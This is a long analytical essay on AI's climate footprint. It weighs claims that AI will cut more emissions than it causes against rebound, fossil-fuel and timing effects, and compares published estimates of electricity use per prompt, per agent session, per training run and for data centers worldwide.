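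The commentator Matthew Yglesias argues in Slow Boring's *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?* (2026) that a valuable new use of electricity raises the level of emissions the world should accept. He imagines a machine that would prevent all cancer in America but need 100 terawatt-hours of new generation. People would build it, and some of its power would come from gas. He takes the amount investors are spending on data centers as evidence that AI is valuable too. But without a carbon price, that spending only shows that investors expect customers to cover the cost of chips and power. Customers might not be willing to pay if the price also included the climate damage.

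Yglesias also worries about the harm to poorer countries. Since American voters dislike both carbon taxes and data centers, he suggests a carbon tax on data centers alone. This would abandon equal treatment, because AI would pay partly for being unpopular while larger emitters paid nothing. It could still be better than no carbon price, because there is a gain whenever a data center avoids a tonne of emissions and doing so costs less than the harm that tonne would have done.

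### Easier to clean up than steel or cattle

A server works just as well on wind power as on coal, so Masley thinks a clean grid would solve the great majority of data centers' environmental problems. Hausfather agrees that AI is much easier to decarbonize than aviation. Many other industries can't eliminate their emissions by changing their electricity supplier. Most steelmakers use coal to strip the oxygen from iron ore, so they need a different process. Cement kilns release carbon dioxide from the limestone itself, batteries are too heavy for long flights, and cattle belch methane.

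They are right about the technology, apart from the embodied emissions of the chips, but companies still have to buy the clean power. Masley himself accepts that data centers use electricity 48% more carbon-intensive than average, and that utilities in several American states have delayed closing fossil plants or proposed new gas plants. He says data centers don't lock in fossil fuels the way vehicles and industry do. That is doubtful where a data center has its own gas turbines, which the IEA expects to supply roughly 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. A turbine can run for decades, and a company that has paid for one has a reason to keep using it.

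AI's small share of total electricity use can also be misleading. Ritchie estimates that AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. But she also cites IEA projections that data centers of all kinds will cause 9% of the growth in global demand over the next five years, and as much as half of the growth in the United States.

Suppose a country adds 50 terawatt-hours of clean generation in a year. If demand stays flat, the country can generate that much less from coal and gas. If new data centers use all of the new supply, it burns as much fossil fuel as before, even if data centers are only a few percent of total demand.

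Masley objects to treating new demand as worse than old. If a factory doubles its electricity use and the local coal plant burns twice as much coal, the climate effect is the same as if a second plant had opened. He is right about that year's emissions, and the country in the example could make the same progress by saving 50 terawatt-hours anywhere else. But a company still planning a data center can choose where to build and how to power it, and those choices are harder to change once the site is running.

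### Using less or changing the supply

The people who have studied heavy AI use mostly think that individual restraint is the wrong thing to focus on. Couch doubts that his electricity use is large enough to make him cut back, but that use has led him to donate to groups that promote clean energy. Hausfather sends simple tasks to smaller models, which use perhaps five to seven times less energy for the same amount of text, and suggests not using agents frivolously, but he doesn't expect the overall trend to change if a small number of heavy users hold back. Masley says that "the main fight that matters is greening the grid".

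If Hausfather halved his use of agents, he would cut his emissions by about 185 kilograms a year. Running the data center on largely clean power would cut them by about 330 kilograms without any change in his habits, and it would also cut emissions from other customers' use.

Users can't choose the power supply. Hausfather had to assume the American average because Anthropic doesn't disclose where its data centers are or what electricity they use. Without that information, customers can't favor the company with the cleaner supply. They directly control only how much they use, so the advice to use less is reasonable for people who run agents all day, even though it won't do much for the climate, but it is hardly worth the effort for someone who asks a chatbot a few questions.

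### Whether critics single AI out

Masley estimates that all the microwaves in America use about 25 gigawatt-hours a day, as much as the city of Seattle. He suggests that if a single national microwave heated everyone's food, people would call it hugely wasteful and go back to conventional ovens, which use far more energy. He thinks people make the same mistake about data centers, because each one serves huge numbers of people from one conspicuous building.

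Masley accuses a UN University report on AI of encouraging the mistake. The report compares the water used in training GPT-4 with the domestic needs of 81,000 people in Sub-Saharan Africa. Masley accepts the number but replies that American beef would look far worse by the same measure, and that readers still can't tell how AI compares with other industries. By his figures, AI emitted about 43 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, about 2% as much as cement production, so cutting cement emissions by 2% would have prevented about as much carbon dioxide as shutting down every AI service.

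Masley's complaint about such comparisons is fair, but his claim that worrying about AI distracts people from larger sources is less clear. He offers anecdotes, such as organizations that refused to buy chatbot access because of the environmental impact of prompts, but no evidence that the people involved would otherwise have worked on cement. The comparison with cement also leaves out how quickly AI's electricity use is growing.

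There is also a practical reason to pay AI more attention than its share of emissions would justify. A few very large companies are now making most of the decisions about new data centers, and those decisions are much easier to change than what a billion people eat. Public opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of American projects in two years, according to a count by the research group Data Center Watch cited in HeraldNet. That may not have reduced emissions, however, since a developer who gives up on one county can build in another with dirtier power.

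## The case that AI will prevent more emissions than it causes

Masley and Ritchie defend AI by pointing out how little carbon dioxide a typical user causes. Others make the bolder claim that AI will cut emissions in the rest of the economy by more than it adds through its own electricity use.

The economist Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's 2006 review of climate change, has made the most careful case. Stern (2024), in *Green and intelligent*, a guest post on Google's website, wrote that AI could help give the world "a chance to stay within 1.5℃" of warming. Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in a journal article with the same title, estimated that by 2035 AI could prevent 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year, while all data centers and AI would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion. They called the case for using AI in this way "not only strong but imperative".

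Al Gore, the former US vice president, told Borenstein and McDermott during COP31 that data centers must run on carbon-free energy but that AI's emissions worry him less than they worry others. He relied on Stern, whom he quoted as predicting that "we will see" a cut of 6 to 9% by 2030. The 2025 article gives savings of roughly that size, but for 2035 and only as something AI could achieve. Six months earlier, in Inside Climate News' *20 Years After 'An Inconvenient Truth'*, Gore had called the growth in power demand "a cause for deep concern, but not panic" and doubted that anyone could hold AI back.

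In the autumn of 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway" and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", according to TechSpot. The heads of AI companies have promised a good deal with little explanation. Sam Altman of OpenAI, in his essay *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that would eventually become commonplace. A few weeks later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that he expected AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat.

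### Known uses and hoped-for breakthroughs

People who expect AI to prevent more emissions than it causes make two arguments. One relies on things AI can already do, such as running power grids, cutting waste in factories and screening materials. The other relies on inventions that much more capable AI might produce, such as cheap fusion power, far better batteries or affordable carbon capture.

Most of the known uses are mundane, such as forecasting wind and solar output. This output changes with the weather, so grid operators keep other power plants on standby, and better forecasts let them keep fewer. Stern and colleagues cite forecasting work by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that raised the economic value of wind energy by 20%, though this need not mean an equal saving in carbon. The IEA's *AI and climate change* lists software that spots methane leaks in satellite images so they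 can be repaired sooner, and software that keeps gas-fired plants close to their best efficiency. Writing about this decade, Brandt and Lesser (2023), respectively Google's sustainability chief and the chair of the consulting firm BCG, called support for such technology "a vital down payment" on emissions cuts.

Materials screening is a borderline case. DeepMind's GNoME program predicted more than two million possible crystal structures, some of which might make better batteries, but somebody still has to make and test them. Stern's own estimate also goes beyond existing tools. In its highest case, 3.0 of the 5.4 billion tonnes come from people eating less meat and dairy because AI has helped make substitutes that taste better and cost no more.

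The breakthrough argument is that AI's small, known emissions are worth accepting for an uncertain chance at a much larger cut. Data centers and AI cause about 0.5% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from energy, according to the MIT professor John Sterman and the entrepreneur Jennifer Turliuk, whom Walsh cites in *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?* Suppose a breakthrough would cut the world's energy emissions by 20%, for as many years as AI had been adding its 0.5%. The expected cut would then equal AI's emissions if AI raised the chance of a breakthrough by 2.5 percentage points. Someone who thinks fusion is quite unlikely could still find those odds attractive.

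Schmidt's remark that the world will miss its climate goals anyway doesn't make AI more likely to prevent more emissions than it causes. Warming rises with every tonne, so a tonne emitted after a missed target still does harm, and probably more harm if damage grows faster than temperature. The remark is a reason to look for new ways of cutting emissions, but it doesn't make AI's own emissions less harmful. Schmidt also leaves out Gore's preferred option of building the AI and running it on clean power.

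Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, points out that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies. Schmidt has since co-founded Bolt, which will power data centers in West Texas with gas at first and add renewables and perhaps nuclear power later (Fortune, 2026). His financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but he would profit if the bet succeeded, while other people would bear much of the loss if it failed.

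### What the savings have to exceed

Both arguments have to meet the same condition:

*additional savings > AI's own emissions + rebound and growth + emissions from cheaper fossil fuels*

Savings are additional if they would not have happened without AI. Amazon says that software for choosing packaging, "along with other packaging innovations", has helped it avoid more than three million tonnes of material since 2015, so AI's share is unknown. Stern and colleagues are stricter. They assume that AI will barely change how fast the world installs solar panels and wind turbines, which are already cheap enough to spread without it, so they credit AI mainly with getting more electricity out of them.

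Even a real breakthrough can do little to cut emissions beyond what would have happened without it. Sterman used the climate simulator En-ROADS to test a scenario in which ideas from AI halved the cost of new nuclear plants. Nuclear power grew much faster and replaced many coal and gas plants, but it also displaced wind and solar farms that would otherwise have been built, and the climate hardly benefited. Carbon capture might do better, since it doesn't compete with renewables in the same way.

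AI causes both operational and embodied emissions, across all its uses. If a company cites the savings from a grid forecast to defend its whole business, it can't count only the electricity used for that forecast.

Rebound effects occur because efficiency makes things cheaper, so people use more of them. A factory that needs less energy per unit can lower its prices and sell more units. For this reason, *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) warns against assuming that better technical efficiency alone will reduce environmental harm. People can also spend the savings on something else. When Sterman asks executives what they would do with the thousands of dollars a year that an electric car saves them, they often mention a family trip to Disney World, and the flight can cause more emissions than the car avoided.

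Faster economic growth has a similar effect on a much larger scale. En-ROADS projects 3.6°C of warming by 2100 instead of 3.3°C if AI eventually raises world output by 25%, while AI's direct emissions would add only about 0.1°C. This assumes that governments adopt no new climate policies. Under a firm cap on emissions, the extra growth would add little warming. Growth is also an odd thing to hold against AI in particular, since better schools would also raise emissions by increasing growth, and the extra income would improve many people's lives. But anyone who claims that AI will reduce total emissions has to count the emissions from this growth, particularly if they also expect AI to transform the economy.

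The last term covers oil and gas. AI helps companies find new deposits, place wells and recover more from old fields, which lowers their costs and therefore prices. Customers then burn more fuel and have less reason to switch to something cleaner. Some of the extra barrels replace barrels from other producers, so only the net increase counts.

Two former Microsoft employees who campaign on this issue, Holly Alpine and Will Alpine, led a study that included both kinds of energy in a model of the world economy. According to Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026), they ran 64 scenarios, and emissions fell only where they assumed that AI did not make fossil fuel producers more productive. The added emissions were roughly 1 to 5% of the energy sector's 2024 total, or three to 13 times what data centers emit now. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade group,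 replied that American producers are supplying more energy while cutting emissions. That doesn't settle the matter, because most of the carbon dioxide from a barrel of oil is released when customers burn it.

The model left out breakthroughs such as fusion and long-duration storage, so it applies mainly to AI's known uses. It still makes Schmidt's bet harder to justify. If cheaper fossil fuels add 1 to 5% to emissions on top of AI's own 0.5%, AI has to raise the chance of the 20% cut by 7.5 to 27.5 percentage points for the expected cut to offset the increase. Someone who expects a great deal from AI may still accept those odds, but the added emissions are no longer small or well known.

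An invented example shows how much the missing terms can matter. Suppose AI is credited with saving 100 million tonnes of emissions in a year, but 40 million of those would have been saved anyway. AI itself emits 20 million tonnes, rebound and growth add 25 million, and cheaper oil and gas add 10 million. AI has then prevented 60 million tonnes and caused 55 million, for a net saving of 5 million. Counting only the credited savings and AI's own emissions would give a net saving of 80 million.

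Stern and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out rebound and AI's effect on emission-intensive activities. They suggest that some rebounds could help, for instance if AI freed up energy for carbon capture. They also count savings only in power, food and road transport. Their article therefore compares additional savings with AI's own emissions but does not assess the rest of the condition.

### Savings that arrive later

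AI is causing emissions now, while many of the savings would come years later. Sterman points out that an invention has to get from the laboratory to a pilot project, and then its backers must raise capital, win over local communities and build factories and supply chains. Stronger AI might greatly shorten the research without speeding up construction much. In *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Sterman and Turliuk (2026) call the emissions that build up in the meantime a "carbon debt".

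If AI causes a tonne of emissions in 2026 and helps avoid a tonne in 2046, the world ends up at about the same temperature as if it had done neither, because warming depends on cumulative emissions. But the world is warmer in between, and some of the damage remains. "Greenland and Antarctica aren't going to magically re-freeze," Sterman says in MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026), and the burned forests and lost homes won't come back either.

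How much this delay matters depends on how much AI adds to emissions before it starts reducing them. If data centers emitted 350 million tonnes a year for ten years and AI then took ten years to save the same amount, the extra warming would peak at about 0.0016°C. That is a real harm spread over billions of people, but if the savings continued afterwards, they could plausibly prevent more damage than the delay had caused. The several tenths of a degree that faster growth might add would be much harder to offset, especially if they made the loss of an ice sheet irreversible.

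Delay also uses up part of the remaining carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. *Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget* explains that a tonne emitted today counts against this budget immediately. If AI uses part of the budget now, other emitters must cut sooner or the world will overshoot the limit.

The objection is a serious problem for fusion but a smaller one for the known uses, since a grid operator can install a better forecasting program this year. In both cases, the people who live through the warmer years may die before the savings arrive, so a net reduction in emissions over the century would not make up for their losses.

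### Which AI the savings need

Most of the new demand for computing comes from large generative models, which produce text, pictures and computer code. Many climate applications use older kinds of AI that do one task, such as predicting the wind or classifying images. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report for campaign groups, Joshi (2026) collected prominent claims about AI's climate benefits and found that most concerned these narrower systems. He found no case in which a consumer tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot was producing large, verifiable cuts in emissions.

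If he is right, much of the saving could happen without most of the new data centers. Stern and colleagues' examples tend to support him. Their sources for DeepMind's wind forecasts and the cameras that track food waste in restaurant kitchens date from 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. A company that cites wind forecasts to justify gas turbines for a chatbot is claiming a benefit that didn't require the chatbot.

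Chatbots and narrow models aren't completely separate. Chatbot revenue pays for better chips and software, which also make narrow models cheaper, and language models can help engineers write the code for a forecasting tool. The link is stronger for scientific breakthroughs, because an AI system that reads the literature, designs experiments and proposes a new reactor would probably need to be a very capable general model. Joshi's search for savings from consumer tools can't rule out a breakthrough from such a model.

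Supporters have difficulty using climate savings to justify the new computing power, because the savings with the best evidence need the least of it and those that may need a lot don't exist yet. Sterman and Turliuk say that very little AI is now used on climate problems. Supporters can reply that advertising and entertainment pay for research that will eventually produce a breakthrough, but they would have to show that the research couldn't go ahead with fewer videos or cleaner power.

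### Savings that nobody has to deliver

If AI helped to limit climate change, many of the people it harms would benefit, which may not be true of its other benefits. A family in Bangladesh may never be able to afford a drug that AI helped to discover, but it would gain from a cooler climate without buying anything.

Putting people at risk is sometimes justified by a benefit they may share. An ambulance may speed through a town, endangering pedestrians, partly because any of them might need it one day. But the ambulance service has a duty to answer their calls. A medical student couldn't excuse speeding to a party by saying that he might save some of those pedestrians once he qualifies. AI companies are closer to the student, since no law or contract obliges them to produce the emissions savings.

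People also can't count on the market to produce these climate benefits. Inside Climate News quotes a statement in which Stern himself warned that the profit motive for such uses of AI may be weak unless governments step in. According to a 2025 IEA report quoted in the same article, there is no momentum that would ensure wide adoption, and the overall effect could be marginal even in 2035. A utility may have little reason to pay for software that mostly benefits the climate, whereas an oil company can sell the extra oil that AI helps it find.

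Voluntary climate pledges are a poor substitute for an obligation. Six years ago Google was confident that it would run entirely on clean electricity by 2030 and remove as much pollution as it produced. It now calls those goals a "moonshot", as an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) reports, and Microsoft describes its own 2030 target as "a marathon, not a sprint". Those goals concerned the companies' own emissions, which they control far more than they control savings by farmers, drivers and utilities. The pledge launched at COP31 asks its signatories to support AI as a climate solution, but it is also voluntary.

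Stern's position holds up fairly well against this objection, because he treats the savings as something governments have to bring about. Schmidt's does not, because he would let AI grow without constraint and leave the people it harms to hope that the savings arrive. A company that shared his confidence could accept a legal duty to make up any shortfall in the savings, which would cost it almost nothing if it turned out to be right.

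## How much electricity and carbon AI uses

All three positions depend on how much electricity AI uses. Published figures range from a fraction of a watt-hour for one question to more than 2,000 terawatt-hours a year for the world's data centers in 2035. AI companies could work out how the electricity used by single requests adds up to the industry's total, but they don't publish enough data for anyone else to do it. Researchers therefore estimate the electricity use of single requests and of the whole industry separately, and the results are hard to connect.

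### One question to a chatbot

The median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, according to the company's paper *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, and the ordinary processors and memory in the same servers used 0.06. Machines that Google keeps on in case of extra demand used half of the rest, and cooling and other overhead used the other half. A narrower method that others already use would give 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt.

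Google calculated its median energy per prompt in an unusual way. As Couch points out, the company calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that answered the middle prompt. The result is a fair guide to ordinary use, but it doesn't show how much energy the heaviest prompts use.

Researchers at Microsoft reached a similar figure by modeling. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for the largest models, with half of all queries using between 0.16 and 0.60. Longer answers use much more energy. Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, explains that the 0.31 figure assumes a typical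 answer of 300 tokens. When a model reasons at length and produces 5,000 tokens, the median rises to 3.91 watt-hours. An earlier version of the Microsoft study, *Energy Use of AI Inference*, gave 0.34 and 4.32, so slightly different figures are in circulation.

Some well-known estimates are much higher. Oviedo and colleagues think these estimates overstate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20 because they are based on models running far less efficiently than they do at companies. Suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts and takes 20 seconds to write an answer. If it serves one person, the answer uses 56 watt-hours. If it serves 100 people at once, each answer uses about half a watt-hour. Someone testing a model on a laboratory server may get a result near the first figure, while a large company with millions of customers gets much closer to the second.

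Multiplying the median energy per query by the number of queries also underestimates the total, because a minority of energy-intensive queries pulls the average above the median. Mytton reports that the Microsoft study estimates a total of 0.73 gigawatt-hours for a billion ordinary queries a day, or an average of 0.73 watt-hours each, more than twice the median. If a tenth of the queries involve long reasoning, the total rises to about 1.7 gigawatt-hours. Using the 0.73 watt-hour average would raise the earlier estimate for ChatGPT queries from 0.35 to about 0.85 terawatt-hours a year, still a tiny part of what AI-focused data centers use.

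None of these figures includes the energy used to develop the model. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, adds a share of that energy and estimates around 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot. Google and Microsoft sell AI and have a reason to prefer low figures, but Epoch AI's separate estimate of 0.3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT query is close to theirs. Estimates for short text answers now differ mostly in what they include.

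### What Hausfather's logs show about agents

Agentic use is much harder to summarize with a single figure, and the best public record of it comes from one heavy user. From May 31 to July 25, 2026, Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which saves a log of every model call to the user's computer. He reported in The Climate Brink that those prompts led to more than 14,000 calls, about 12 per prompt, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. His best estimate of the data center electricity used is 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of roughly 70 to 330.

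That works out at about 150 watt-hours per prompt, some 600 times the energy of a median chat prompt. Multiplying Hausfather's 1,138 prompts by the usual chat figure would have given about 0.3 kilowatt-hours for the whole eight weeks. He averaged 3 kilowatt-hours a day but used 11 on his heaviest day, when several agents were working through a large geographical analysis at once.

Most of those 3.2 billion tokens were text that the model had already processed. A language model has no memory of its own between calls, so when an agent opens a file or runs a command, the software sends the model the entire conversation again with the new result at the end. Couch found that his agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions came to almost 20,000 tokens before he had typed anything.

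Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens, adds 2,000 at every step, and processes the whole context each time. After 50 steps it has added only 100,000 tokens but processed about 3.5 million. After 100 steps it has processed nearly 12 million. Doubling the number of steps more than triples the tokens processed, so one long session can use much more energy than several short ones with the same total number of steps.

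Companies save energy by caching, which means storing the results of earlier processing so that the model can reuse them. In Hausfather's logs, 96% of the tokens were cached text that the model read again, and 0.4% were text it wrote. Nobody outside the companies knows how much energy a cached token takes. Hausfather assumed it takes 10% as much as a fresh one, because Anthropic charges 10% as much for it, and tried 1% and 25% as limits. That assumption accounts for most of the range from 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours. Reading cached text would take about 60% of the energy in Hausfather's central case if the energy for the other kinds of token follows the price ratios that Couch uses.

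Couch's median session used an estimated 41 watt-hours, compared with about 600 for Hausfather. Couch's session was much smaller, with 24 calls and 592,439 tokens. Hausfather's involved more than a hundred calls and around ten million tokens, partly because his main agent started others to help it. Per million tokens, the estimates are 69 watt-hours for Couch and about 60 for Hausfather.

The two estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Both men relied on Anthropic's prices to estimate the energy of cached text, and Couch's figures were one of the three methods that Hausfather used. Couch started from an Epoch AI estimate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and calls his own work "napkin math". In one partly separate check, he found that his use came to about 75 watt-hours for each dollar at Anthropic's listed prices. At that rate, $10 billion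 of annual revenue would mean the company needed about 85 megawatts for inference, close to an outside estimate of at least 80. This check would probably have revealed a large error in his figures.

Estimates for agents can look very inconsistent when people count different kinds of tokens. For example, Masley's calculator gives 459 watt-hours for a session of only 100,000 tokens, which seems to conflict with Couch's estimate. If those are all newly written tokens, Couch's rate would give 195 watt-hours, and the two estimates would differ by a factor of about two.

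| Use | Energy (watt-hours) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 | *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* |
| Ordinary query to a very large model | 0.31 (half fall between 0.16 and 0.60) | Oviedo and colleagues |
| 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, with a share of development | 0.6 | Ostrovsky |
| Query with long reasoning | 3.91 | Mytton |
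| Couch's median agent session | 41 | Couch |
| Hausfather's average agent prompt | 150 (60 to 290) | The Climate Brink |
| Hausfather's median agent session | 600 (250 to 1,200) | The Climate Brink |

### Training a model

In 2019, Emma Strubell and two colleagues drew attention to the emissions from training with an estimate of about 284 tonnes for an automated search for a better language model. In 2021, other researchers estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes. People still quote both figures, but they are for models much smaller than current ones.

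The best recent case is Olmo 3, a family of open models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) estimated that developing it used 12.3 gigawatt-hours and emitted 4,251 tonnes. The 100-megawatt site in the earlier example would use that much electricity in about five days. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the Microsoft study's group of very large models starts at 200 billion.

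The final training runs, which produced the models the institute released, emitted 647 tonnes. Development, which included experiments, failed runs and tests of different settings, emitted 2,757 tonnes. Making artificial training data on a separate supercomputer added 675, and manufacturing the chips accounted for the remaining 172. Development took 82% of the computing time, excluding the artificial data, compared with about half in the same group's earlier study of simpler models.

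The share that goes to trials has grown because training now has more stages. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and this stage still uses most of the energy in the final runs. Developers then adjust the model in several further steps, each with settings that they can choose well only by testing them. For some of these steps, more than 97% of the computing time went to trials.

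Reasoning models need an extra-long version of reinforcement learning, a training step in which the model attempts many problems, software checks the answers, and the training program adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The Olmo 3 reasoning model wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average. Its final adjustment used 98 megawatt-hours, 17 times as much as that of the version that only follows instructions, and 87% of the energy went into writing the attempts. The chips that adjusted the model spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for more attempts.

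The 17-fold difference is real, but 98 megawatt-hours is less than 1% of the project's total. The base model used for both versions took 1,515 megawatt-hours. Reinforcement learning accounts for a larger share if the experiments behind it are included, since they took at least ten times as much computing time as the final runs. Its share would also be larger at a company that used it on a larger scale.

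### What frontier models probably need

The leading companies publish no accounts like this, so outsiders can only estimate the scale. Ostrovsky puts the final run of a recent frontier model at around 10²⁶ calculations. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours. Each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts, and the overhead that Morrison and colleagues use roughly doubles the total, so the run would need about 100 gigawatt-hours. At the average carbon intensity of American electricity, generating that much would emit about 34,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, eight times as much as the whole Olmo 3 project. The figure would be lower with newer chips and higher for a larger run.

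Ostrovsky also compares the energy used in the final run of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, with what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. If that means all their energy, including gasoline and heating, the total is roughly 300 gigawatt-hours. Counting only household electricity would give less than 20, which is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. Comparisons with towns and homes are common in this field, but they can be ambiguous by this much.

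Development probably uses more electricity than final training at these companies too. Morrison and colleagues cite an analysis of financial disclosures in which final runs made up only 10 to 23% of research computing at three AI companies. If electricity use follows spending, a research program that uses 100 gigawatt-hours for final training uses roughly 400 to 1,000 in total. Part of that total goes to other models, so it can't all be attributed to one. Even 1,000 gigawatt-hours is less than 1% of the electricity AI-focused data centers used in 2025, though several companies run such programs at once and their models keep growing.

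Open models add much less. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share them, produced about 60,000 tonnes of emissions, give or take 24,000. That is around ten weeks of emissions from the 100-megawatt site. The estimate covers only published open models, so it is a lower bound for the industry.

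### The world's data centers

Estimates of the industry's current electricity use and emissions agree fairly well. The IEA estimates that it used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, while a UN report described in *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026) estimates 448 terawatt-hours and 189 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Climate Divide Data Centers*, from the German research group Öko-Institut, estimates at least 170 million tonnes. It counts emissions from the grids that physically supply the data centers and ignores clean power that companies have bought on paper. The IEA expects emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which implies a starting figure of around 175 million.

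Multiplying the 155 terawatt-hours used by AI-focused data centers in 2025 by the world average carbon intensity of electricity gives emissions of about 67 million tonnes. This is a rough figure, because some AI runs in other data centers and the AI-focused ones may be on cleaner or dirtier grids than average. The electricity use averages about 18 gigawatts, which fits with Ostrovsky's estimate that AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide by mid-2026. For the United States alone, *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) projected that AI servers could add 24 to 44 million tonnes a year.

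Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA's latest outlook, published in November 2026, projects that data centers will consume about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, slightly more than the 950 it projected earlier. Their electricity use would roughly double while their emissions rose by 70%, so each kilowatt-hour would cause about 15% less carbon dioxide than now. The improvement would vary by region. According to Kommersant's *МЭА* (2026), the agency expects that by 2030 gas will supply 60% of the electricity for American data centers and coal about half for Chinese ones, while renewables will supply 70% in the European Union.

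### Why forecasts for 2035 differ so much

*Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), by the energy research company BloombergNEF, projects that data centers will use 2,354 terawatt-hours in 2035, or 7% of the world's electricity. That is nearly two and a half times the 950 terawatt-hours the IEA projects for 2030. If data centers' electricity use kept growing after 2030 as fast as the IEA expects it to grow before then, it would reach about 1,860 terawatt-hours in 2035. The five-year difference would therefore explain about two-thirds of the gap between the two projections.

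BloombergNEF also seems to start from a higher base. It describes its forecast as a quadrupling, which implies a starting point of nearly 600 terawatt-hours rather than 485. The rest of the disagreement is about whether growth will slow. The IEA projects that emissions will rise by 70% by 2030 and then by less than a fifth over the next five years, which suggests that growth will slow, although cleaner electricity could explain part of the change.

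The agency found that shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections had made the fastest near-term scenarios less likely, and that a shortage of the memory used in AI chips would last at least until the end of 2027. It also noted that data center investment now depends on outside capital, so it could slow if investors become less optimistic. After 2030, the agency sees a real chance that growth will exceed its projection.

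BloombergNEF instead forecasts American data centers' power demand from chips, using a model it released in July 2026 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). The model's base case is about 118 gigawatts by 2030, and its high figure is 207 gigawatts by 2033. A chip-based forecast will be too high if many chips sit in warehouses waiting for power, while a forecast that gives more weight to today's bottlenecks will be too low if companies overcome them, for example with onsite gas generation.

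Forecasts also go out of date quickly. TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF's 2035 forecast for American data centers is 194 gigawatts, 83% higher than the one it published the previous December. BloombergNEF can't be very sure of a ten-year projection that it changed this much in about seven months. The IEA's forecasts have been steadier, and its forecast for 2025 was about right, but one accurate year is weak evidence that its forecast for 2035 will be.

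### The Harvard study of American data centers

Researchers at Harvard have tried to work from individual data centers instead of national averages. The United States has no public list of its largest data centers, so they compiled one of 403 hyperscale sites and checked each against satellite images. *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026) describes the published results. Between May 2024 and April 2025, the sites used 68 to 99 terawatt-hours, or 1.5 to 2.2% of American electricity, and caused about 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions (range 21 to 31 million), roughly as much as Denmark emits.

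The electricity estimate depends on how much power each site could draw and how much of that capacity it used. The study's preprint, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), gives an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts per site. The researchers couldn't observe the actual load, so they assumed an average of 58% of capacity in their central case and tried values from 48% to 70%. At 58%, the 403 sites would use 82 terawatt-hours a year. The range from 68 to 99 terawatt-hours reflects only the different load assumptions.

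To estimate emissions, the researchers assigned each data center to the regional grid that supplies it. They assumed that every power plant on that grid served the data centers in proportion to its output, so a plant producing a tenth of the region's electricity supplied a tenth of their power. This method gives average emissions, which could be quite different from marginal emissions.

Both versions of the study put electricity use at 82 terawatt-hours, but emissions fall from about 45 million tonnes in the June 2026 preprint to 25.7 million in the published study. In the preprint, the sites' electricity was 48% more carbon-intensive than the national average, the percentage Masley accepts, and 90% of their demand was on grids dirtier than average. In the published study, only about a quarter of demand was on such grids. Dividing the published emissions by the electricity use gives 313 grams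 per kilowatt-hour, about 15% below the national average of 370 that the preprint used.

The lower figure is more believable. In both versions, gas supplied about 38% of the electricity and coal about 15%. A typical gas plant emits around 400 grams per kilowatt-hour and a coal plant around 1,000, so that mix should produce roughly 300 grams, far below the preprint's 545. This undercuts the best-known evidence that American data centers run on unusually dirty electricity, at least for that period. Ostrovsky thinks their supply has since become slightly dirtier than the grid's, as more of them have turned to gas.

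Electricity use and emissions vary widely by location. Virginia has 142 of the 403 sites and accounts for about a quarter of their electricity use. Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa together account for more than half. Dominici reports that a unit of electricity in Wyoming caused more than twice the emissions of one in Oregon.

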